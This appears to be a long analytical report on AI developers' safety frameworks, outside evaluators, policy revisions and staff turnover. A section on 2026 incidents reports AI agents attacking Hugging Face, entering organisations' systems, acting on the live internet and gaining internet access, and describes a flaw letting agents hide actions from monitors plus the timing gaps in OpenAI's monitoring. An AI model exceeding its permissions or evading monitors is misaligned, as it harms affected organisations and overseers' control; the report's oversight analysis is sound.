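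| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's study begins, as a good check should, with claims that could turn out to be false. One is that models have not tried to undermine OpenAI's safeguards during internal use, which the evaluators can check against records of flagged behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

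Even so, thezvi argues that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. The evaluators have no access to the company's internal chat system and can talk only to certain people, and the projects last only weeks or months. The most serious objection is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans a second study with Transluce in early 2027 of how test results affect decisions to release a model. That study would answer part of the objection if it goes ahead with real access to those decisions.

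An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. But if staff believe Balesni, evaluators will learn less from interviews at OpenAI, regardless of what access their contracts allow.

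Anthropic's arrangement has weaknesses too. Its first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing against such commercial ties, and Anthropic lists financial independence among the things an evaluator needs. METR comes much closer to that standard than Accenture. Anthropic has also sorted its other outside evaluators into three tiers. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the tiers differ in access and in whether the evaluator needs permission to publish.

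Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objects that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice, while six people will struggle just to read everything. He is right about the volume, but six people don't need to read everything if they can draw their own samples from complete records. The terms suggest that METR can do this at Anthropic. The accounts published by late November describe what the evaluators may do but not what they have found, so it won't be clear whether this works until METR publishes its findings.

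### Do audits become rituals?

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, doubted that more auditing would help. In *The Audit Society* (1997) he described how auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the rest of British public life. Auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations responded by producing records that auditors could check. These audits, which Power called rituals of verification, reassured people but revealed little about the quality of the work. When something went badly wrong, the usual response was to demand more audits.

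An AI developer could build a database of approvals and have an auditor confirm each year that every training run has an entry. The developer and the auditor could both spend a good deal of money on this without anyone asking whether the head of safety reads the requests. Brundage and colleagues warn that their own proposal could turn into a box-ticking exercise, and they cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as an example of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients.

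The best reply to Power's critique is that whether an audit becomes a ritual depends on how people arrange it. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that a different arrangement can work. Industrial plants there used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) found that those auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the plants then cut their air and water pollution, which goes beyond the better paperwork one would expect from Power's critique.

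This reply works better for some claims about AI than for others. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's emissions, and an auditor can check almost as reliably whether an approval came before a training run or whether the tested model was the one released. But auditors have no comparable instrument for measuring whether a model is safe. Power's objection still has a lot of force on that question, and an auditor who certifies a model as safe gives people more reassurance than the evidence supports.

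From 2028 Illinois will require large AI developers to hire their own auditors. The experiment suggests this is risky, because it is close to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The state could reduce the risk by assigning auditors to developers, collecting the fees itself and paying a second team to repeat a few checks in each audit. Repeating checks is probably the easiest of these to add to an existing law, and would soon show which auditors had only looked at the signatures.

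## Repairing or rewriting a requirement after it fails

Suppose a developer's framework promises to run the weapons test on "every new model", and a year later the company changes this to "every new family of models". The company has repaired the rule if it made the change because evaluators found that testing each small variant took weeks and taught them nothing. It has clarified the rule if everyone inside meant families all along and other people misread it. It has weakened the rule if it made the change because the test would delay a variant due for release next month. Outsiders can't tell from the new wording which of these happened.

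### Telling the three apart

Four questions help an outsider work out which kind of change a company has made.

| Question | Suggests repair or clarification | Suggests weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company give a dated reason? | It cites test results or complaints from before the change | It appeals to flexibility in general, or explains itself only after a release |
| What replaces the old rule? | Something that does the same job, with an owner and a start date | Nothing, or a hope of doing better |
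| Did it keep a record of exceptions? | The log shows the same trouble several times | There is no log, or the only exception is for a model about to launch |
| When would the old rule next have applied? | Not for some time, or the company has already obeyed it | Within weeks |

A clarification also has to lead to the same decisions the company made in past cases. If the new wording would have allowed a model that the company held back, it changes the rule.

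The timing of a rewrite can be misleading, because staff often discover that a rule is unworkable only when they first try to follow it. A company can also be right to weaken a rule that costs a lot and protects nobody, but it should say that it is weakening the rule so others can debate whether the saving is worth it.

Two early changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy illustrate these questions. In October 2024, a year after publishing the policy, the company reviewed its compliance and found several shortfalls, which it listed in its revision log (Anthropic, 2026). The latest evaluations had finished three days after their three-month deadline, and some had left out basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed testing.

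The change from quarterly to twice-yearly testing looks mostly like a repair. The company published its exceptions and a reason, and a thorough test twice a year may well find more than a hasty one every quarter. But being three days late would not by itself justify adding three months between tests, and a model can improve a great deal in that time.

In May 2025, the same month it first put its security standard into effect, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that the company no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting round its safeguards. That reason is respectable, and the change may have been sensible, but it weakened a rule that was about to apply, and nothing replaced the lost protection.

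### Exceptions that become normal

A requirement can also weaken while its wording stays the same. The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained how in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Pairs of rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They calculated that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint, so they accepted the risk. Rings on later flights were also damaged, some more severely. Each time, engineers and managers followed the official procedure, found a technical reason to accept the damage, and flew again. They had begun to compare each flight with earlier flights instead of with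 the original design. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised waiting because the forecast was far colder than for any earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, which was incomplete, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. Vaughan concluded that the managers had largely followed the rules, and that years of accepting damage had made the warning look weak. When she began her research, she had expected to find that managers knowingly broke rules to keep to a schedule.

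Vaughan studied one disaster closely, already knowing how it ended. Engineers accept small surprises in every complex machine, usually without harm, and they cannot use her account to predict which surprise will be fatal. They can still learn from it to keep referring back to the original standard.

Suppose a framework blocks any model that completes more than 20% of the tasks in the weapons test. The reviewers let a model through at 22% because it is only a tenth over the limit. If they let each later model exceed the last accepted score by another tenth, the sixth model released can score about 35% (20 × 1.1⁶), even though nobody decided to raise the limit that far. The owner can prevent this by recording every exception against the original 20% and having someone read all the exceptions together once a year.

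NASA's standard weakened without anyone rewriting it. Anthropic, by contrast, numbers its revisions and keeps the old versions online, so its largest revision is unusually easy to compare with earlier versions.

### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

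Williams and Freund compared the two versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. The table draws on their comparison, but its last column is a judgement.

| Subject | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards | It promises delays only in scenarios that depend on competitors | Weaker |
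| Current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons (ASL-3) | Required | Anthropic keeps them whatever competitors do | About the same |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry | Weaker |
| Written case that risks are under control once a model can do AI research | Required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Recommended to the industry, at a much higher level of ability | Weaker |
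| Reports on overall risk | No regular report across all models | A public Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models used only internally | Stronger |
| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards, largely undefined | A public roadmap with specific goals that are not binding | More specific, less binding |

The old promise always had exceptions. Its first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection. This second exception was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that the promise was binding.

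### The company's reasons

When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) reported that the old policy had partly worked. The policy had pushed the company to build better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months.

The thresholds had worked less well, because Anthropic often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

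The safeguards for later levels raised a different problem. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that described the highest level of security for a model's weights as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, added an internal reason. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy might force it to slow down while competitors did not. Gallagher quotes him as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

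His account of how a strict rule can damage the measurement it depends on is worth taking seriously because it does not flatter the company. But Anthropic could have reduced the pressure on the measurement without removing the consequence, by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said no well-established organisations existed to review its risk reports, and Williams and Freund replied that it could do more to help create them.

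Anthropic's main argument was that one developer pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the danger depends on what every developer does. If the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but calls it likely enough to prepare for.

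### What the critics replied

The argument assumes that a pause would not change anyone else's behaviour. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signalled serious risk and might have led governments or competitors to act. They think a report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model would not have the same effect. Anthropic answers that its uncertain test results make a weak case for asking others to act. That answer is strong for biology in early 2026, but would be weaker for a future model that is obviously dangerous.

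Any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument. If several do, each will continue because the others are continuing. As Gallagher points out, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate promises that cut their returns.

Williams and Freund also argue that if no company can safely act alone, as Anthropic says, Anthropic should campaign harder for rules that bind all of them. They suggest easier promises that it could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain level of ability.

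Yet they came to view the revision more favourably after first reacting negatively. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they would rather it state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would break. Existing safeguards also stayed in place. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers disagree and want Anthropic to reverse the change.

The answers to the four questions are mixed. Anthropic dated its decision and explained it at length. It also replaced part of what it removed, since Risk Reports cover matters that the old policy left out, but a report is not a substitute for a promise to stop.

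The timing also counts against the company. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold at which the old policy required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. It admitted that ruling out that the model had crossed it was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. To its credit, it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold.

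On balance, Anthropic repaired its reporting and weakened its promise about pausing. Describing the whole revision as either one would hide half of it.

### What is left of the promise

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

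Neither promise covers a situation that Anthropic considers likely, in which several companies are close together in AI development and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but outsiders cannot hold it to a commitment only to consider pausing.

Much therefore depends on how Anthropic defines a capable enough model, and it has revised that definition twice since February. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. In April the company explained that this meant doubling the overall rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a model would not meet the threshold if AI greatly accelerated research but other causes kept overall progress steady.

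The definition is hard to write, and both choices are defensible, but each rules out a reading under which a model might have crossed the threshold sooner. Anthropic announced the April change as a clarification that did not significantly alter the policy, but acknowledged in its changelog "some substantive changes" in how it defined the threshold. When a definition keeps changing in one direction, it is worth comparing the latest version with the first, as Vaughan's account suggests.

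Other revisions strengthened oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that works alongside the board, the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. In July the company stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all ordinary staff and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead, because it was growing and some details were highly sensitive. Other staff get minimally redacted versions, but fewer people can now notice when a report leaves something out.

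By 2 April Anthropic had met two of the roadmap's goals, one of which was to start several ambitious research projects on security. Starting a project is an easy goal to meet, so Anthropic was sensible to replace this one with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some cited their competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Their views may have affected the grades, but anyone can check the change in wording by comparing the companies' old and new frameworks.

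The companies gave themselves different degrees of freedom to change their safety requirements. In the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In February 2025, Google DeepMind described the safeguards in its framework as recommendations for the industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In a framework published the same month, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the framework's critical level of risk.

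OpenAI's version is the easiest to supervise because the company must announce when it uses the exception, which would let outsiders start a record of its adjustments. Google DeepMind's wording gave no procedure for deciding that others had failed to adopt enough safeguards, so the company could lower its own without announcing it.

During the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support depended on several large companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that each could verify. No company promised to go first. The proposals also did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

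If each company promises to stop only when the others do, they can all keep their promises without any of them stopping. An outside body that set the same standard for everyone would solve this problem. Gallagher compares this with American accounting, where companies don't write the standards for their own audits. An independent board writes the rules for company accounts, and a federal regulator oversees the board. The comparison fits the institutions better than the content of the standards, because accountants agree far more about how to measure revenue than AI researchers do about how to measure danger.

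### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed after the summer of 2026

Four incidents forced OpenAI and Anthropic to repair their internal controls. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' computer systems during tests. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet.

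Both companies stopped some of their work, though the word "pause" covered quite different things.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running frontier models in its research computing clusters on tasks that could execute code or reach the internet | It assessed each task before letting it resume; many tasks involving its Astra model were still paused in mid-August |
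| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Still on hold in mid-August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, after the September incident | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity evaluations by outside testers, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks, until about the end of August |

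The first three rows come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the fourth from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, and the last from Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). All the rows are based on the companies' own statements.

OpenAI's most useful change was to broaden its monitoring, which had concentrated on its riskiest internal uses and frontier training, to cover much more of what models do with tools. Software checks a model's activity as the model produces each piece of text and passes anything worrying to automated investigators, which review the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes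 to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Work now stops unless someone can show that it is safe. Anyone who wants to continue during a launch has to find evidence, which is harder than ignoring a warning. But the two periods together allow up to an hour between a concern and a pause, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

OpenAI estimated that the system adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors, and a manager looking for savings next year will notice that figure. If OpenAI then relaxes the rule, the record of alerts will show whether the change repaired the rule or weakened it. A log with 400 false alarms and no real ones would support relaxing the rule, as long as someone had tested that the system could detect a real problem.

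OpenAI said that before its largest training run it would carry out smaller runs, check its safeguards and gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. This comes close to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's old policy required something similar at one threshold, and its new policy recommends it to the industry. Aircraft makers and nuclear operators have to convince a regulator that can refuse approval, whereas in August OpenAI was judging its own case.

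The September incident came about a month after OpenAI announced these measures, so the measures had left gaps. OpenAI said it contained the incident, which would be some evidence that the monitoring worked. Then, before resuming training, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. The company reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out a more difficult route.

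ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic seconded 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. The company also planned new rules for outside testers and changes to containment, monitoring and the models themselves. A secondment can put skilled people on a problem within days, which hiring can't. But the product teams will want their engineers back, so Anthropic needs to decide which of the new duties will become permanent jobs.

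Outsiders have so far confirmed more of the weaknesses than of the repairs. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review they had carried out at OpenAI earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards it was using, but that they had not verified this. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so those organisations can at least compare its account with their own records.

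METR's embedded evaluators at Anthropic had published no findings by late November. Letting METR test the same weaknesses again would be the quickest way to settle the question at either company. At OpenAI, someone could also pick ten alerts at random from the log and check how long each took to reach a person and whether the work stopped when it should have.

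## How staff turnover affects a new requirement

Many of the 150 product engineers whom Anthropic lent to security work will presumably return to their old teams, and some will later leave the company. The engineers who take over their work will have to maintain fixes for problems they never saw.

Turnover is the rate at which people leave an organisation and are replaced. Managers tend to see it as a loss, and it often does set back a new safety requirement. But if existing staff have never taken the requirement seriously, the organisation may need new people to carry it out properly.

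### What leaves and what arrives

Suppose the evaluator who set up a developer's weapons test resigns after eight model releases. The written procedure lists the questions to ask the model but leaves out other things she knew. The model does better when it can check its own work, and a sudden run of refusals usually means someone has left a safeguard switched on. A replacement who doesn't know this could ask the same questions and get a lower score from a more dangerous model.

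When the person who set a rule leaves, the reasons behind it can be lost. Suppose a launch manager requires staff to repeat the whole evaluation if the finished model scores more than five points above the early version. She chose five because repeated runs of the same model had differed by up to four points, but she never wrote this down. Her successor may think the number is arbitrary and raise it to ten, without knowing that a six-point increase is already larger than the differences seen between repeated runs.

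The test also loses the person responsible for it. Her name may stay in the document for months while questions about the test go to an inbox that nobody reads. Her successor gets her title but not the standing she earned by once stopping a release.

Small offices are especially vulnerable to turnover. If Cal OES has only the two proposed staff for SB 53 reports, and each independently has a 15% chance of leaving within a year, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. One departure would lose the office half its experience of the work.

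A new evaluator might ask why the test gives the model only one attempt at each item, a question her colleagues stopped considering long ago. She may also have expertise that the team lacked, such as several years in a virology laboratory.

Newcomers' priorities are harder to predict. A former nuclear plant inspector may expect a company to prove that a model is safe before releasing it, while someone from a start-up that nearly ran out of money may see a missed launch date as the worst possible outcome. Either could change how a team treats a requirement, particularly if they manage the team.

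Newcomers also learn from what their colleagues do. If reviewers have drifted into accepting scores of 35% against a written limit of 20%, a new reviewer is the person most likely to find this odd during her first few weeks. But she will probably come to see 35% as normal unless the team changes its practice first.

### Fifty people and thirty facts

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) uses a computer simulation to study this race between newcomers and the organisation they join. The simulated organisation has 50 people and a shared code, which represents the beliefs built into its rules, procedures and customs. The people and the code each have beliefs about 30 facts.

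Each fact has a value of +1 or −1. A belief can also be 0, which means no opinion. People start with random beliefs, so the average person has ten facts right, ten wrong and no opinion on the rest. The code starts at 0 on every fact. Nobody can observe the facts directly. People change their beliefs only by copying the code, and the code is updated only from the beliefs of people who have more facts right than it does. March calls both processes learning.

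Four rates control what happens in each round.

| Rate | What it controls in the simulation | A rough equivalent at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Socialisation, p₁ | The chance that a person who disagrees with the code on a fact adopts its belief | How quickly new evaluators accept the team's usual way of testing |
| Code learning, p₂ | How readily the code adopts the majority view of the better-informed people | How quickly the written procedure changes when the best evaluators disagree with it |
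| Turnover, p₃ | The chance that a person leaves and a newcomer with random beliefs takes the place | Resignations and dismissals, with a replacement for each |
| Outside change, p₄ | The chance that a fact flips to its opposite | New models that behave differently from old ones |

Suppose that in one round, one of the facts is that a model does much better on the weapons test when it can use a search engine, but the code is wrong about this.

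1. The simulation compares everyone with the code on all 30 facts and finds that 12 people have more right than the code.
2. On the search-engine question, eight of these 12 people disagree with the code and four agree with it, a margin of four. The chance that the code keeps its wrong belief is (1 − p₂)⁴. This is about 66% if p₂ is 0.1, and about 6% if p₂ is 0.5.
3. At the same time, each person who disagrees with the code adopts its belief with probability p₁. If p₁ is 0.9, about seven of the eight well-informed dissenters give in. If it is 0.1, about one does.
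4. With turnover of 10%, an average of five people leave, and five newcomers with random beliefs replace them.
5. With outside change of 2%, an average of 0.6 of the 30 facts flip, or about three facts every five rounds.

If the code kept its wrong belief in step 2 and socialisation was fast, almost no well-informed people will still disagree with it in the next round. The code will then probably stay wrong, even though most of the best-informed people had the right answer one round earlier.

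Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, reduced the model to a single fact, which makes it possible to calculate the odds exactly. Suppose nobody leaves, and only one person has the right answer. In each round the code adopts that answer with probability q. If it doesn't, the person gives in with probability p, and the right answer disappears for good. The chance that the organisation ends up right is therefore

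q / (q + p(1 − q))

The chance is 11% when socialisation is fast (p = 0.9) and the code changes slowly (q = 0.1). Slowing socialisation alone (p = 0.1) raises it to 53%, and also making the code change quickly (q = 0.9) raises it to 99%. In March's full simulation, the organisation also ended up knowing the most when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to conform.

### When turnover helps the code

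Turnover made the average person in March's simulation much less knowledgeable, because people learn from the code for as long as they stay and replacing them with newcomers lowers the average. Jo's simplified version, with only one person, gives an idea of the size of the effect. If the fact never changes and p is one half, the person is right in the long run with probability 1 / (1 + u), where u is the turnover rate per round. That is 91% with 10% turnover and 67% with 50%.

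After 20 rounds, moderate turnover had improved the code if people conformed quickly, but any turnover had harmed it if they conformed slowly.

The rules for copying explain this pattern. A newcomer has about ten facts right, which is rarely more than the code has right once it has had some time to improve. She becomes useful when she has learned most of what the code contains but still disputes a few points, because the code may be wrong on one of them. With fast socialisation, she reaches this stage after a round or so but quickly loses her remaining differences, so the organisation needs a supply of new people. Slow socialisation delays this stage but makes it last longer. At 10% turnover, people stay for an average of ten rounds. By then, someone with a socialisation rate of 0.1 has adopted only about 65% of the code's beliefs that she did not share at first, so many people leave before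 they know enough to correct anything.

Newcomers in the simulation know less than the people they replace, and they help only because their beliefs differ. March suggests that knowledge may depend on "maintaining an influx of the naive and ignorant". He adds that the benefit shrinks if the organisation chooses recruits whose beliefs are already close to its code. A safety team that hires only people who liked its published framework would therefore gain less from turnover.

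Turnover matters most when the world changes. March ran the simulation with 2% of the facts flipping each round. Without turnover, the code improved for a while and then got worse until its beliefs were no better than chance. With 10% turnover, its beliefs stayed moderately accurate throughout.

The decline happens because all 50 people eventually share the code's beliefs. Nobody is then left to correct the code, so its beliefs stay fixed while the facts change. A belief that is right today will be right after t rounds if the fact has flipped an even number of times. The probability of this is ½(1 + 0.96ᵗ), which is 72% after 20 rounds and 56% after 50.

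An AI developer whose evaluation team has worked together for years could have the same trouble. The team might agree completely on which tests matter, but it might have reached that agreement when models could not yet use tools.

### How far to trust the simulation

Chanda and Miller tried to rebuild March's model from his published description but could not reproduce his graphs. March gave them his original program, which had three features that his article either left out or described differently. Chanda (2021) reports in *Mandating Code Disclosure is Unnecessary* that removing these features made March's theoretical findings stronger.

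*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* (Rodan, 2005) added several features of real organisations to the simulation and found that low turnover still helped and still offset the harm from fast socialisation. Jo found that the best rate of turnover rises as the world becomes less stable. In the version with one person, one fact and both learning rates at one half, the best turnover is about 19% a round if the fact has a 2% chance of flipping, and about 31% if it has a 10% chance. Even with the best rate of turnover, people know less in a less stable world. Jo also found a case in which the organisation does best early on with no turnover, because the one person already has the right answer and the code adopts it quickly.

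A real organisation cannot use any of these percentages as a target, because a round has no fixed length. Turnover of 10% a round is modest if a round is a year, but if a round is a month, only 28% (0.9¹²) of the original staff remain after a year.

In the simulation, every fact is also equally important and every departure is random. But at a developer, one evaluator may hold knowledge that nobody else has, and the people who leave may be those who most disliked how the company treated its safety promises. The company would then lose dissent, which is what newcomers contribute in March's model.

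### Teams and hierarchies

How much an organisation forgets when people leave also depends on how it makes decisions. In *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, Carley (1992) used simulations to compare teams to hierarchies, in which people advise managers above them. The simulated organisations faced a series of similar problems, each too complex for one person to have all the information or understand all of it. People based their decisions on their own past experience, and from time to time some of them left.

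Teams generally learned faster and better, but hierarchies suffered less from high turnover. This advantage was greatest when the organisation could not divide the problem into separate parts. Carley concluded that an organisation's memory lies partly in individuals and partly in who advises whom, and that the damage from turnover depends on where that memory is kept.

A decision to release a model is hard to divide among specialists because the danger can come from a combination, such as a moderate risk found by a biologist and a weak safeguard found by a security engineer. If five evaluators make these decisions together, they may become very good at it, but replacing two of them could disrupt their shared understanding. If they instead advise a head of safety who has seen the last ten releases, she may remember that the biologist's predecessor always rated risks too high, and correct for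 it. However, much of that knowledge would be lost if she left, and Carley's simulation did not include the departure of one particular person at the top.

These results come from simulated people who learn by simple rules, so they are a reason to look for the same pattern in real organisations, but they aren't evidence that it exists there.

### Shops with strict and lenient managers

The best-known field study of turnover and strict procedures, Ton and Huckman's *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), used 48 months of data from the American stores of a large retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service.

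The researchers then separated stores by process conformance, meaning how strictly managers hold work to prescribed standards. Stores with higher turnover performed markedly worse if managers tolerated departures from the standard procedures, but turnover made no difference where managers enforced the procedures.

A likely reason is that new staff in a strict store can do the job by following the procedure, whereas in a lenient store they depend on colleagues who have worked out their own methods. When those colleagues leave, the store loses those methods.

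The researchers did not assign managers to stores at random, and a manager who enforces procedures may also be better at hiring, training or planning shifts. Poor results can also drive staff away, although monthly figures make it easier than yearly ones to tell which came first. Ton and Huckman limit their advice to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks. That describes filing an incident report on time fairly well, but not deciding whether a model's strange behaviour amounts to deception.

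### Thirty divisions of one agency

Research on a public agency suggests that some staff turnover can improve performance. Wynen, Van Dooren and colleagues (2019), in *Linking turnover to organizational performance*, followed 30 of the agency's divisions over time. For tasks with high process conformance, performance improved as turnover rose from a low level, then fell as turnover rose further.

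Wynen and colleagues use "process conformance" to mean the extent to which prescribed standards and rules exist for a task, while Ton and Huckman's retail study uses it to mean how strictly managers enforced them. These are different measures because an agency can have many rules that nobody follows. Ton and Huckman found that turnover made no difference in the strict stores, while Wynen and colleagues found that it had both good and bad effects on rule-bound tasks.

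March's model could explain the inverted U. In the simulation, moderate turnover helped when newcomers learned the organization's ways quickly, and a division with many rules may teach them quickly. The study did not measure how quickly people adopted the division's beliefs, so this is only a guess. Another possible explanation is that the first people to leave were the weakest performers.

Comparing divisions within one agency avoids some of the problems of comparing agencies with different laws and employers. But the turnover rate at which one agency does its best work is a poor guide to the best rate for another agency, or for a team that tests AI models.

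### How new staff made a ritual real

Unlike these two studies, András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) examined whether newcomers agreed with the policies they had to carry out. It is a case study of a government agency in a formerly communist country. Under outside pressure, the agency adopted a new budgeting policy that its established officials opposed. At first the agency displayed the policy while these officials kept allocating money the old way, which is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described.

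But the agency needed people with technical skills to keep up the appearance of following the policy, so it hired some. These new staff believed in the policy, and as their numbers and influence grew, they made it an ordinary part of real decisions.

An AI developer might hire three experienced safety auditors mainly to reassure legislators. The auditors have their own professional standards and may have friends in the field who will ask about their work. If the company gives them real work and later promotes one of them, the requirement may gain supporters it lacked when it was announced.

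Tilcsik studied a single agency, so the study cannot show how often new staff change an organisation before they conform to it. March's model suggests that one believer among 50 colleagues would usually conform if socialisation is fast. A group that arrives together has a better chance of changing the organisation, because its members can support one another and keep their beliefs for longer.

Staff turnover can also turn a requirement from a working practice back into a formality, even if the company's written policy stays the same. Suppose that over two years four of the six people who believed in a requirement leave, and the company replaces them with people who regard it as paperwork. The reports still arrive on time, but nobody holds up a release any more.

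### Where failures are rare

People discover mistakes later in safety work than in retail or budgeting. A shop manager soon notices when new staff leave shelves empty. But if a new evaluator runs the weapons test badly, the score looks reassuring, and the company may not find out for years. Turnover could therefore make a safety requirement less effective well before it affects any figure that managers watch.

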